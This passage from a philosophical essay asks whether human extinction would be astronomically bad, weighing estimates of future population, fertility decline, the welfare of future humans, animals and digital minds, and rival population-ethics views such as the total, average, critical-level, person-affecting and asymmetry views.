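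This gives some reason to discount the majority's first answer, but it doesn't show that everyone who thought carefully would agree with Parfit. After the reminder, 61 percent of the Americans and half of the British participants still disagreed with him, and they can hardly have overlooked the future when they had just read about it. The reminder was also one-sided. A paragraph about the people who die might well have moved answers in the other direction.

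It also doesn't help Parfit much that 86 percent of the people focused on existential risk agreed with him in the control scenario. Only 28 people answered that question, and the researchers had recruited them through a newsletter and online groups where Parfit's argument would be familiar. Many had probably chosen the cause because they already found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for working on existential risk.

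Public opinion might matter for policy even if it can't settle the moral question. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that policy on catastrophic risks should rest on the majority's view of future lives. Its author counts those lives because he sees no good reason to prefer a stranger alive today to a stranger in the future, but he allows that most people may disagree. But the British majority disagreed with Parfit in the control scenario and agreed with him in the utopian one, so a government that wanted to follow the public would first have to judge how long and how good humanity's future is likely to be.

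## How many people might the future hold, and would their lives be good?

On Parfit's view, how bad extinction would be depends on how many people the future would otherwise contain and how good their lives would be. Estimates of the number range from under 30 billion to 10^52. Nearly all of that gap comes from different assumptions about how long humanity will last, whether it will leave the Earth, and whether future minds will run on computers.

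### People on Earth

Sagan (1983) reached his figure of 500 trillion by assuming that 5 billion people, roughly the population of his time, would live in each of the 100,000 centuries of the next ten million years. He chose ten million years because it is the typical lifespan of a successful species, and made no allowance for the power of technology to protect us or destroy us.

MacAskill instead bases his estimate on how long the Earth will stay habitable, which is about a billion years, or ten million centuries. If only a billion people lived in each century, about a tenth of today's level, 10,000 trillion (10^16) people would be still to come. Bostrom gets the same number by assuming that the Earth can sustain at least a billion people at a time. Both use a fifth of Sagan's population over a period a hundred times as long, so their total is 20 times his. But the sun sets the billion-year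 limit, and neither writer predicts that humanity will last that long.

### People elsewhere, and minds in computers

The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars. If people settled 0.1 percent of them, or 100 million, and each settlement had 10^16 inhabitants over its lifetime, as many as MacAskill allows for the Earth, the total would be 10^24, or a trillion trillion people. MacAskill adds that we could reach eight billion other galaxies.

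Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, then 10^23 people could be alive at once. Dividing that by the number of seconds in a century gives more than ten trillion potential lives lost for every second of delay.

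Bostrom also made an estimate for digital minds, which run on computers. He cited an estimate that a civilisation with very advanced technology could use one star to power 10^42 computer operations per second, and assumed that simulating a human brain takes at most about 10^17 operations per second. One star could therefore run 10^25 minds, and the supercluster could run 10^38. By this reckoning, a century's delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives of ordinary length.

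Bostrom extended both calculations to the whole reachable universe in his 2013 paper. For biological people, he assumed that one planet per thousand stars could support a billion humans for a billion years. He put the total at 10^34 years of human life, or 10^32 lives of a hundred years each. At 10^18 years per planet, that implies about 10^16 planets and 10^19 stars. For digital minds, he supposed that a star lasts 5 billion years on average. With 10^25 minds per star, the total is about 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives.

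He calls these figures lower bounds and says that changing his more debatable assumptions by a few orders of magnitude makes little difference. They are lower bounds only on what would be possible if the technology worked and somebody chose to use the stars this way. But if computers can't have experiences, the estimate falls from 10^52 to 10^32, and if nobody can travel between the stars, it falls to about 10^16. Any of these numbers would make extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, provided future lives count as much as present ones.

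### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Bostrom does not think we should develop technology as fast as possible, even if every second of delay means trillions fewer lives. His reason is that a delay only postpones the settlement of space, while an existential catastrophe prevents it altogether.

Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of its value, as much as we would gain by raising the probability of getting that future by one percentage point. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The delays we could realistically cause are much shorter. A ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so it would be worth accepting to cut the risk by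 a millionth of a percentage point.

The comparison depends on giving later lives the same weight as earlier ones. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a ten-year delay would reduce the total value by almost a tenth, and speed would matter a great deal. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject such discounting, and he thinks the conclusion could still hold with a modest amount of it.

According to the forum reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use Bostrom's title phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, although he meant the loss from expanding late.

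### The possible number and the expected number

The estimates so far describe what could happen if things went well. The astronomical value thesis depends on the *expected* number of future lives, which weights the number of lives in each possible future by how likely that future is. The following table shows this calculation with invented probabilities for someone fairly pessimistic about humanity's prospects.

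| What happens | Probability | Future lives | Contribution to the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out within a few centuries | 90% | 3 × 10^10 | 2.7 × 10^10 |
| Humanity stays on Earth for a billion years | 9.9% | 10^16 | about 10^15 |
| Humanity settles 0.1 percent of the Milky Way | 0.1% | 10^24 | 10^21 |

The expected number of future lives is about 10^21, and almost all of it comes from the last row, in which humanity settles the galaxy. Yet this person is 99.9 percent sure that the actual number will be at least 100,000 times smaller. If she lowered the probability of settling the galaxy to one in a million, she would still expect about 10^18 lives. The last row would contribute less than the row above it only if its probability were below about one in a billion.

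In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimated that the future will contain about 10^30 lives in expectation, mostly in scenarios where humanity spreads to other galaxies and the vast majority of people are digital. Even on extremely pessimistic assumptions about the more expansive scenarios, he expected around 10^28. For comparison, he cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have lived so far.

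Such estimates stay large even under heavy doubt. Judging a future of 10^30 lives to be a hundred times less likely takes only two zeros off the expected number. To bring that number down to the size of history so far, we would have to be nearly certain that humanity will never settle space and will not last long on Earth either. Such certainty is hard to justify, because nobody has shown whether settling other stars is feasible. A large expected number doesn't mean that a large future is likely, though, and some people who accept the number doubt that such unlikely outcomes should guide what we do.

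### Falling birth rates

People might also have too few children for the future to be large. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* has a diagram in which each stick figure stands for ten billion future people. He would need five million figures to show everyone who would live if the Earth had 10 billion inhabitants for another 500 million years. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate that only three figures would be left if the whole world came to have the United States' 2020 birth rate of 1.66 children per woman.

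On this projection, fewer than 30 billion more people would be born. About 120 billion have been born already, so four-fifths of all human lives would be in the past.

The number is so small because a population that shrinks by the same fraction in every generation has a finite total. Each generation replaces itself if women have about 2.05 children on average. At 1.66, each generation is 1.66 ÷ 2.05, or about 81 percent, as large as the one before. The world now has about 140 million births a year, or 4.2 billion in a generation of 30 years. If every later generation were 81 percent of the previous one, the total would be

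4.2 billion × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 4.2 billion ÷ 0.19,

which is about 22 billion. Geruso and Spears get a somewhat higher figure because they follow the United Nations' central projection until 2100 and only then let each country move towards 1.66.

The exact birth rate matters less than one might expect, as their other scenarios show.

| Long-run children per woman | Region or country with about this rate | Share of all human lives still to come | Year when births fall below 10 million |
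|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 2270 |

Geruso and Spears don't claim that this will happen or expect the decline to continue until humanity dies out, but they argue that low fertility has so far been hard to reverse. They looked at 27 countries with reliable records where the average number of children over a woman's lifetime had fallen below 1.9 for some group of women born since 1950. In none of them has it risen above 2 again. They also cite a forecast by the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90 percent chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

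The world's population may begin to decline earlier than demographers expected. The United Nations forecasts that it will rise from about 8.3 billion today to a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. In a study described in АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026. If current trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

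A common reply is that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears point out that this would require these groups to keep having more than two children per woman and most of their children to stay in the group. Researchers have found that children of high-fertility parents tend to have more children, but only slightly. In one simulation Geruso and Spears cite, even a small group with consistently very high fertility took about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

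Seven centuries is a tiny part of a billion years. If the population fell to 500 million and then grew by 0.1 percent a year, it would be back at 10 billion in about 3,000 years. So a temporary decline would hardly change the number of people who could ever live, even if it lasted for many centuries. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf criticizes Spears and Geruso's later book on the subject for dismissing the possibility that future generations will develop different preferences on their own. The record of 27 countries over a few decades can't rule that out for the next thousand years.

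Population decline could still do lasting damage if it led to extinction or left humanity permanently unable to recover. The forum post *Depopulation and longtermism*, which summarises the version of the argument in the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*, makes this the main concern. It warns that there might be only a few hundred million people within a few centuries, and that a fairly small disaster could then end humanity's prospects. Geruso and Spears add that a shrinking population would have fewer scientists and engineers to develop the technology a better future might depend on.

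This seems right, but a few hundred million people are still a lot. If people live for 80 years, 10 million births a year are enough for a population of about 800 million, roughly as many as in 1750. At American fertility rates the population would then halve about once a century, so it would take about another 1,600 years to fall to 10,000, and only if no large group started having more children in all that time. Depopulation is therefore best treated as one more contributor to existential risk. If it had an even chance of ending in extinction, it would halve the expected number of future people, but half of 10^24 is still an enormous number. The objection is a much bigger problem for anyone who treats the largest estimates as forecasts.

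### Would human lives be good?

If future lives were bad on balance, their huge number would make extinction preferable. Bostrom assumes that the lives lost through delay would have been worth living, and he calls this a weak, or undemanding, assumption. He says that people commonly think most lives today are worthwhile, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilisation able to provide good conditions for everyone might not choose to.

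The history of human welfare over the last two centuries is encouraging. In 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five; today about one in 25 do. Life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, and extreme poverty, once normal, now affects roughly a tenth of the world's people. Bostrom expects that further technological and moral progress could remove many of the diseases, injustices and biological limits that still make lives worse.

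Larger populations may also help make people better off. Geruso and Spears report that nearly all theories of economic growth predict higher productivity per person in a larger population, partly because more people can specialise and come up with new ideas. If those theories are right, the futures with the most people need not be the ones where people are worst off.

However, two hundred years of progress are weak evidence about the next million years. We also can't tell from health and income whether a life is worth living. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. A commenter on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a forum post that lists such arguments without endorsing them, raises the writer Thomas Ligotti's suspicion that even well-off people live in suffering and deceive themselves about it. It's hard to see what evidence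 could settle that. Most people would say they are glad to be alive, and we need a good reason to disregard their answers.

### Animals

As humanity has progressed, the number of animals people raise for food has grown hugely. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, and keep a large share of them in crowded industrial farms. Suppose that there are three living farmed animals for each person, and that each animal's life is bad enough to cancel a third of the good in a human life (both figures are invented). Humans and their farmed animals would then add nothing to the world's total wellbeing. If the animals' lives were worse than that, their combined contribution would be negative.

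The essay *Longtermism animals and depopulation* argues that longtermists have to include animals in their calculations. It judges futures by their balance of pleasure and suffering, and concludes that a moderately low and stable human population would be best for both humans and animals.

Wild animals make the question harder still, because there are far more of them and many species produce thousands of young that die almost at once. Some people conclude that life in the wild is mostly bad. Even if they are right, that doesn't make human extinction good, since wild animals would go on living and dying without us, perhaps for hundreds of millions of years. Bostrom points out that humanity does little to help them now but might be able to in future. He adds that if helping them is important enough, a technologically advanced civilisation that failed to do so could count as a "flawed realisation"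 of humanity's potential, one of his types of existential catastrophe. People could also make things worse by taking wildlife to other planets.

Even if animal suffering on present-day farms makes total welfare negative, the expected value of the future depends mostly on scenarios with vast populations, and people who settle other stars may have no need to farm animals. Farming matters more as evidence about human character. People who had no wish to hurt animals, and could have afforded to treat them better, have caused enormous suffering because it made food cheaper. The same could happen to any beings that are useful and unable to protect themselves.

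### Digital minds and the chance of vast suffering

Digital minds make up nearly everyone in the largest estimates, so if they can have experiences, how good the future is would depend mainly on how good their lives are. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* introduces the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A world with many such beings could contain much more happiness than one with the same resources and only humans. But whoever controls the computers might not care whether the minds running on them are happy, and could copy a suffering mind as easily as a happy one.

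The forum post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* uses the common term *s-risk* for a scenario with an astronomical amount of suffering. How much this possibility matters depends on its probability and on how bad it would be. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there's an 80 percent chance of a good future worth +1, a 19 percent chance of one worth 0, and a 1 percent chance of vast suffering worth −*k* (invented figures again). The expected value is

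0.80 − 0.01 × *k*,

which is positive as long as *k* is below 80. Someone who thinks an hour of the worst agony outweighs many hours of happiness may well put *k* higher than that. A negative utilitarian, who aims only to reduce suffering, would give no credit for the happiness at all.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that future people would make wise use of the option to stop, but they still conclude that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. The best reason to agree with them is that most people want happiness for themselves and those they care about, while very few want others to suffer for its own sake. Attempts to create good lives should therefore be much more common than attempts to create bad ones. But suffering can also be a by-product, as it is in farming, and people's good intentions towards their own friends and family do little to prevent that.

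Few people who prioritise preventing suffering want humanity to die out, and commenters on the forum post give several reasons. Conflict and political polarisation make both extinction and vast suffering more likely, so people worried about either have reason to reduce them. Humans are also the only animals that might one day relieve suffering in nature, or even on other planets. And if aliens would otherwise take over the resources we would have used, our extinction might not reduce suffering. The original poster replies that humans may turn out to be too cruel, indifferent or backward to relieve suffering in nature or on other planets.

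A long human future seems more likely than not to contain more good than bad. But the evidence comes from a short period of history and from guesses about minds that don't exist yet, so nobody can be very confident.

### How far short of the best?

In their 2025 *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that a civilisation could survive and have a future well worth having, yet still fall far short of the best it could achieve. A rich, free and peaceful society might lose most of the possible value through one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating its digital minds.

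A society may also have to get several independent things right. Suppose the value of its future is the product of five factors, such as how it treats digital minds and how it uses the resources of space. If it achieves 70 percent of what is possible on each, it reaches only about 17 percent of the value of the best future (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the factors are added instead, the same society reaches 70 percent. Someone who thinks extra value tapers off once everybody has a very good life would expect a prosperous civilisation to come close to the best.

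How good the future is likely to be bears on whether survival should be the main goal. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving and, if it does, can expect to achieve 30 percent of the best possible value. Its prospects are then worth 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent of the best. Making survival certain would raise that to 30 percent, whereas making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 90 percent. Nobody can do either completely, and the comparison shows only how much room there is for each improvement, not which is easier to make.

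Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for people acting out of impartial concern for humanity. It tells them to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The Forethought article *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this rule, arguing that even for people who put the far future first, many other projects rival reducing existential risk in expected value. Extinction would still be a great loss, since 30 percent of an astronomically valuable future is still astronomically valuable. But on this view, someone can accept the largest population estimates and still work on making the future better rather than more likely.

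## Is it a loss if future people never exist?

In two imagined worlds, a catastrophe kills 8 billion people and leaves a few survivors, whose lives are equally comfortable in both. In the *continuing world*, the survivors have children, and another 10^16 people with good lives follow, about as many as Bostrom and MacAskill think the Earth could support. In the *empty world*, the survivors choose to have no children. Nobody who lives in the empty world would have been better off in the continuing one. If the empty world is still worse, the reason must be either the people who never exist or something other than anyone's wellbeing, such as the value of humanity itself.

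The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and sorts views on extinction into three groups. On an *equivalence view*, which Torres holds, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. The two worlds are then equally bad, since the same people die in both. On a *further-loss view*, being extinct is also bad, so the empty world is worse. *Pro-extinctionists* think being extinct is better than carrying on. Nearly all of them agree that the catastrophe itself is terrible, but they prefer the empty world once the catastrophe has happened.

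This classification shows whether a view counts the absence of future people as a further loss, but not how large that loss is. The astronomical value thesis requires the loss to be astronomical, and many further-loss views don't make it that large.

### The total view

The total view ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing. Suppose that each future life is worth 10 units and that each of the 8 billion victims lost 5 units by dying early (the units in these examples are invented). The loss from the early deaths is 40 billion units, and the loss from having no descendants is 10^17 units, which is 2.5 million times as much. Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the loss is so large on this view because each additional good life improves the outcome by the same amount, no matter how many people there already are.

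The best argument for the total view is that a good life is good for the person who lives it, and it's hard to see why that should count for less just because other people have lived at other times and places. The view also treats happiness and misery alike. Almost everyone agrees that adding a tormented life makes the world worse, and the total view holds that adding a happy life makes it better for the same kind of reason.

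The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of very happy people, some sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living would be better. For example, 10^18 people whose lives are worth 0.2 units each have twice the total of the 10^16 people with lives worth 10 units, so the total view ranks the larger population higher. Parfit imagined the people in such a population as never suffering but having nothing except "muzak and potatoes".

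This might even count against human survival. Mogensen points out that people displace wild animals. Populations of land vertebrate species have declined by 28 percent on average over forty years. If most wild animals have lives barely worth living, and many more of them would live if we were gone, then choosing between humanity and wildlife is partly a choice between fewer very good lives and more barely good ones, and the total view might favour the animals. Mogensen doesn't try to work out which total is larger, and he notes that only our descendants could protect life on Earth from the brightening sun.

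Some philosophers keep the total view but change what it adds up. They measure each life on two scales, one for higher goods such as understanding and friendship and one for simple pleasures, and they compare totals on the lower scale only when totals on the higher one are equal. No quantity of simple pleasures can then outweigh one life with higher goods in it. But the slightest gain in higher goods would also outweigh any amount of suffering that counts only on the lower scale, and many people will find that no easier to accept.

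Other objections don't depend on lives that are barely worth living. According to an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton argues that the utilitarian view can't explain why postponing extinction matters terribly if the future would be a utopia but not if it would be a dystopia, since the dystopia might contain more total happiness. The view also conflicts with ordinary beliefs about having children. McMahan observes in *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* that most of us don't think we are obliged to have children simply because their lives would be worth living. A defender of the total view can reply that people have other reasons and rights that outweigh the value of another happy child, but the view still implies that a couple who remain childless leave the world worse than they could have made it.

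### Averages, diminishing value and critical levels

The *average view* ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because a huge number of barely good lives pulls the average down. Suppose that 120 billion people have been born so far and that their lives average 5 units. The average stays at 5 in the empty world but rises to almost 10 in the continuing world, where nearly everyone who ever lives has a life worth 10. The empty world is therefore worse, but by no more than 5 units, however many descendants there would have been. If nobody follows, the 8 billion early deaths lower the average by a third of a unit, so losing the future is about 15 times as bad as those deaths. If future lives were worth only 4 units each, they would lower the average, and the empty world would be better.

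Parfit objects to the average view with a case in which tyrants torment most people, making their lives much worse than nothing. The tyrants promise truthfully that any new children will suffer slightly less than their parents. Having the children would raise the average, so the average view recommends it. Most philosophers find this absurd, but other people are less consistent. Non-philosophers whom Mogensen and his colleagues asked to compare concrete populations tended to approve of adding miserable people if that raised the average. When asked about the principle in the abstract, people leaned slightly the other way.

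*Variable value views* are a compromise. They multiply the average by a number that grows with the population but levels off, so that extra lives matter a great deal when there are few people and hardly at all when there are many. For a population of *N* people, suppose that the multiplier is

*N* ÷ (1 + *N* ÷ 10^12),

which is close to *N* for small populations and never exceeds a trillion. With the same lives as before, losing the future is about 265 times as bad as the early deaths. These views share a weakness with the average view, which is that the value of a new life depends on people it will never affect, including people who died thousands of years ago.

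*Critical-level views* add up wellbeing across lives after subtracting a fixed amount *c* from each. A life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above *c*. If *c* is 2, each future life in the example contributes 8 units instead of 10, and lives worth 0.2 units make the world worse, which blocks the repugnant conclusion. Another argument for a positive *c* is that it gives one long, unified life worth 10 units more weight than two short lives worth 5 each.

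The objection is that some lives worth living then make the world worse. If *c* is 12, a life worth 10 units contributes −2. Twelve such lives contribute −24, whereas one life of agony, worth −10, contributes −22. Adding the person in agony would therefore be better than adding the twelve people who are glad to be alive. With a lower *c*, the example has to use contented lives that are less good, but the problem remains.

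For each view, the table compares the loss from having no descendants with the loss from the 8 billion early deaths. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for 10^24 descendants, enough to fill part of the galaxy.

| View | Loss with 10^16 lives at stake | Loss with 10^24 lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.5 million times the early deaths | 250 trillion times |
| Critical level of 2 | 2 million times | 200 trillion times |
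| Variable value | 265 times | 265 times |
| Average | 15 times | 15 times |
| Critical level of 12 | a gain, 500,000 times as large | a gain, 50 trillion times as large |

On the average and variable value views, extinction is a serious further loss, but Bostrom's huge population estimates add almost nothing to it. On a critical-level view, the stakes are astronomical unless future lives would be close to the critical level, and whether we should hope for the future or dread it depends on whether those lives would be above or below that level. Mogensen thinks most animals' lives would fall below a level high enough to deal with the repugnant conclusion. The lives of some digital minds probably would too. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted an economy of minds copied from human brains, in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. That future might be very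 good on the total view, but it would be a moral catastrophe on a critical-level view.

The figures of 15 and 265 depend on counting only human beings. Mogensen cites Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, who showed that when the population we can't affect is large enough, average and variable value views behave much like a critical-level view with *c* set at that population's average. The animals that have already lived vastly outnumber the people. Suppose 10^22 animals have lived, with an average wellbeing of −1. Adding 10^16 people at 10 units would raise the average by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit, but 8 billion early deaths would lower it by far less, so losing the future would be 2.75 million times as bad as those deaths. Even miserable people would improve the average if they were less miserable than the animals, which is a poor reason to want humanity to survive. Life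 on other planets would count too, so anyone who accepts these views would also need to know how much wellbeing any aliens have.

### No one to complain

Person-affecting views reject this adding and averaging. On these views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and the 10^16 descendants would never exist if humanity went extinct. Jan Narveson, an early defender of the idea, wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The best argument for this is that morality seems to be about how we treat people. Corey Katz gives the example of an erratic driver who injures somebody. The victim is entitled to resent the driver, demand an apology and sue. Nobody is entitled to do these things on behalf of a child who was never conceived.

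Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, develops this thought using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because an objection to a principle has to come from someone the principle would burden, and people who never exist bear no burdens. On this view, if everyone freely and happily decided to have no children, nobody could reasonably object, and the end of humanity would wrong no one.

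Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that she has assumed the crucial point. Contractualism alone doesn't imply that possible people can't have a claim to be brought into existence. That conclusion also requires the premise that nobody can be harmed by never existing, which a contractualist can deny. This seems right, but if possible people have claims, every couple who could have had another happy child has left someone's claim unmet, and there is no limit to the number of people with a claim on us. Contractualists who deny the premise would need to explain why those claims are usually so weak.

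Finneron-Burns's argument also concerns only whether extinction would be *wrong*, so a contractualist could agree that it would wrong no one and still think a world without people would be worse. But the alternative explanations have problems too. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) finds that moral philosophers have given no promising account of why it would be wrong for humanity to end by ceasing to reproduce.

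### The non-identity problem

A woman is taking a medicine that would harm a fetus. If she conceives now, her child will have a painful condition but a life still worth living, with a value of 4. If she waits three months until the treatment is over, she'll have a healthy child whose life has a value of 9. It seems clear that she should wait. But a different egg and sperm would produce a different child, so waiting wouldn't help the child with the condition, who would never exist. If she conceives now, neither child can complain, because the first would otherwise never have lived and the second never exists. So on a person-affecting view, conceiving now makes nothing worse.

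The *non-identity problem* applies to whole populations. Suppose that a government can either conserve the world's resources or use them up. Its choice will affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. If using up the resources leads to ten billion people with lives worth 3 units each, instead of ten billion others with lives worth 9, it is worse for none of them. A view that implies this outcome is not regrettable is mistaken.

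We could fix this without changing the verdict on extinction by saying that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one where people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. On this principle, the woman should wait and the government should conserve. The principle doesn't apply when we compare the empty world with the continuing one, because the empty world has 10^16 fewer people. But accepting it gives up the original argument for person-affecting views, because it means accepting that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Anyone who does so needs a new reason to ignore the people who would never exist.

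The problem also affects people who give no weight to the number of future lives. Southan (2022) notes in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* that Greaves and MacAskill offer a version of longtermism that doesn't rely on the disputed value of adding people. On this version, we should improve the lives of the many people who will probably exist. But most ways of improving the distant future would also change who lives in it, so on a strict person-affecting view it is hard to say who would benefit.

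### The asymmetry

Strict neutrality about creating people holds that new lives make an outcome neither better nor worse. This also has the awkward consequence that it does no harm to create a child who will suffer terribly from birth to death. Many philosophers instead hold that there is a reason against creating miserable lives but none for creating happy ones. McMahan named this the *asymmetry* in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981). The strongest point in its favour is that it fits what most people believe about having children.

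If future people's suffering counts against a world but their happiness counts for nothing, extinction might seem desirable. If 10^16 people would otherwise live, and 1 percent of them (10^14) would be miserable at −10 units each, the empty world would be better by 10^15 units, however happy the other 99 percent would be.

Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow, because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral is always bad, and the asymmetry's defenders already have to give up that assumption. His argument builds on the work of the philosopher John Broome. Three outcomes for two people, Ann and Ben, illustrate it.

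| Outcome | Ann's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B only adds a life worth living to A, so according to the asymmetry it isn't worse than A. C is better than B, because the same people exist in both, and in C they have more total wellbeing and share it equally. So C isn't worse than A. Yet the only differences between A and C are that Ann loses a unit, which is bad, and that Ben exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Ben's existence has therefore cancelled out the badness of Ann's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

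"Neutral" also can't mean "equally good". In one outcome, Ann lives alone at 5 units. In a second, she and Ben both have 5, and in a third, she has 5 and Ben has 6. If the second and third were each exactly as good as the first, they would be exactly as good as each other, but the third is plainly better. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to say that an outcome with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the outcome without that person.

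The good lives, which make up 99 percent of those in the continuing world, can neutralise the bad ones in the same way, so the asymmetry doesn't imply that humanity should die out. However, Mogensen shows that greedy neutrality also cancels good effects. Suppose Ann has 5 units of wellbeing if she lives alone, but if Ben comes into existence, she has 6 and he has 1. It would be better if each had 5. But that outcome only adds Ben and leaves Ann at 5, so it isn't better than Ann living alone. The outcome where Ann has 6 is worse than the one where each has 5, so it can't be better than her living alone either. So even if human survival had some other great value, the new happy lives might cancel it out. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can avoid calling extinction desirable but will struggle to call it bad.

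Defenders still need to explain why the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to create her, if the happiness a child would enjoy is no reason to create her. One answer is that creating a miserable child gives someone a bad life, whereas not creating a happy child deprives nobody of a good one. That explains why nobody can complain about not existing, but not why the happy child's good life gives us no reason to create her. Anyone who already thinks that happiness matters for its own sake will find this answer incomplete.

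### Is coming into existence always a harm?

Benatar takes the asymmetry further and applies it within a single life. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone who exists. Never existing therefore has the advantage of avoiding pain, and the missing pleasure is no disadvantage because nobody is deprived of it. Since every life contains some pain, he argues, everyone would have been better off never existing. He concludes that it would be better if there were no more people, although he wants humanity to end by having no children and not by killing anyone. Häyry and Sukenick (2024) trace the long history of such thinking in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* and describe Western philosophy as a reaction to it.

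His best argument is that this view explains common beliefs. We think we have a duty not to create people who would suffer, but no duty to create people who would be happy. We may pity a sick child, but we don't mourn the happy people who could have lived on an uninhabited island.

Mogensen replies by comparing two lives, each with two periods. The first life contains one unit of mild pleasure in each period and no pain. Benatar says we should be indifferent between this life and never existing. The second life contains 5 units of bliss in one period and 1 unit of mild suffering in the other. It is surely better than the first, because anybody would accept a little pain for that much more happiness. But if the first life is no worse than never existing, and the second is better than the first, then the second can't be worse than never existing. Benatar could avoid this conclusion only by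 denying that a person is ever better off accepting some pain for the sake of greater happiness later.

Benatar makes the same mistake as others who use the asymmetry to argue for extinction. Even if pain counts against existence and pleasure is only neutral, it doesn't follow that the two together are bad. This reply doesn't address his separate argument that our lives are much worse than we think.

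### McMahan's extinction intuition

McMahan now rejects half of the asymmetry. He has a strong intuition that extinction would be the worst outcome that could practically happen. In the conference paper *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) examines his attempt to justify this intuition and sets out her own, more neutral view.

McMahan starts from Jonathan Glover's case in which everyone takes a pill that makes them as happy as possible but infertile. Taking the pill is better for everybody alive. If it still makes things worse, the reason must involve the people who could have had good lives and now never will. McMahan holds that these possible people matter for their own sakes, not just as contributions to a total, even though they never exist. He also holds that a good life benefits whoever lives it.

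Like Schell's sterilising substance, Glover's pill rules out violence and early death as explanations for our dread of extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes a similar point against people who treat the badness of extinction as evidence that creating happy lives is valuable. It argues that extinction would usually frustrate the wishes of people alive now, so we need to imagine a case where it wouldn't. It imagines a world where everyone chooses not to have children, and concludes that this case casts doubt on the value of new happy lives. McMahan considers nearly the same case and concludes the opposite, so the example alone is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

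Roberts grants all three of McMahan's claims but argues that his conclusion still doesn't follow, because a person can matter without all of her losses mattering. She proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On her view, a child who is hit by a car suffers a loss that counts. A child who would have been happy but is never conceived also suffers a loss, but it doesn't count because the child doesn't exist in that outcome. McMahan has to show that losses of this second kind count too, and Roberts thinks he hasn't.

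One of McMahan's arguments is that since we have a reason, for the child's own sake, not to create a miserable child, we must also have a reason to create a happy one. Roberts answers that her principle explains the difference, because the miserable child exists in the outcome where it suffers, while the happy child doesn't exist in the outcome where it misses out.

His other argument imagines that we could populate a distant planet, where very many people would have good lives and a much smaller number would certainly have bad ones. If happy lives count for nothing, only the misery matters and we must leave the planet empty, which he finds unacceptable. Roberts agrees that populating the planet is permissible, but she thinks this is because each future person would face a gamble with excellent odds, as when parents choose a risky treatment that will probably give their child a much better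 life.

This reply is ingenious, but it has an unwelcome implication. She accepts that we may choose the world with the populated planet even though it would be worse than the world without it, because some of the people there turn out to be miserable. Humanity's future will also contain some miserable people. So on her view we may let humanity continue, but the resulting world would be worse than the empty one unless every life in it were worth living. Many people drawn to neutrality won't want to accept this, and would do better with Mogensen's greedy version.

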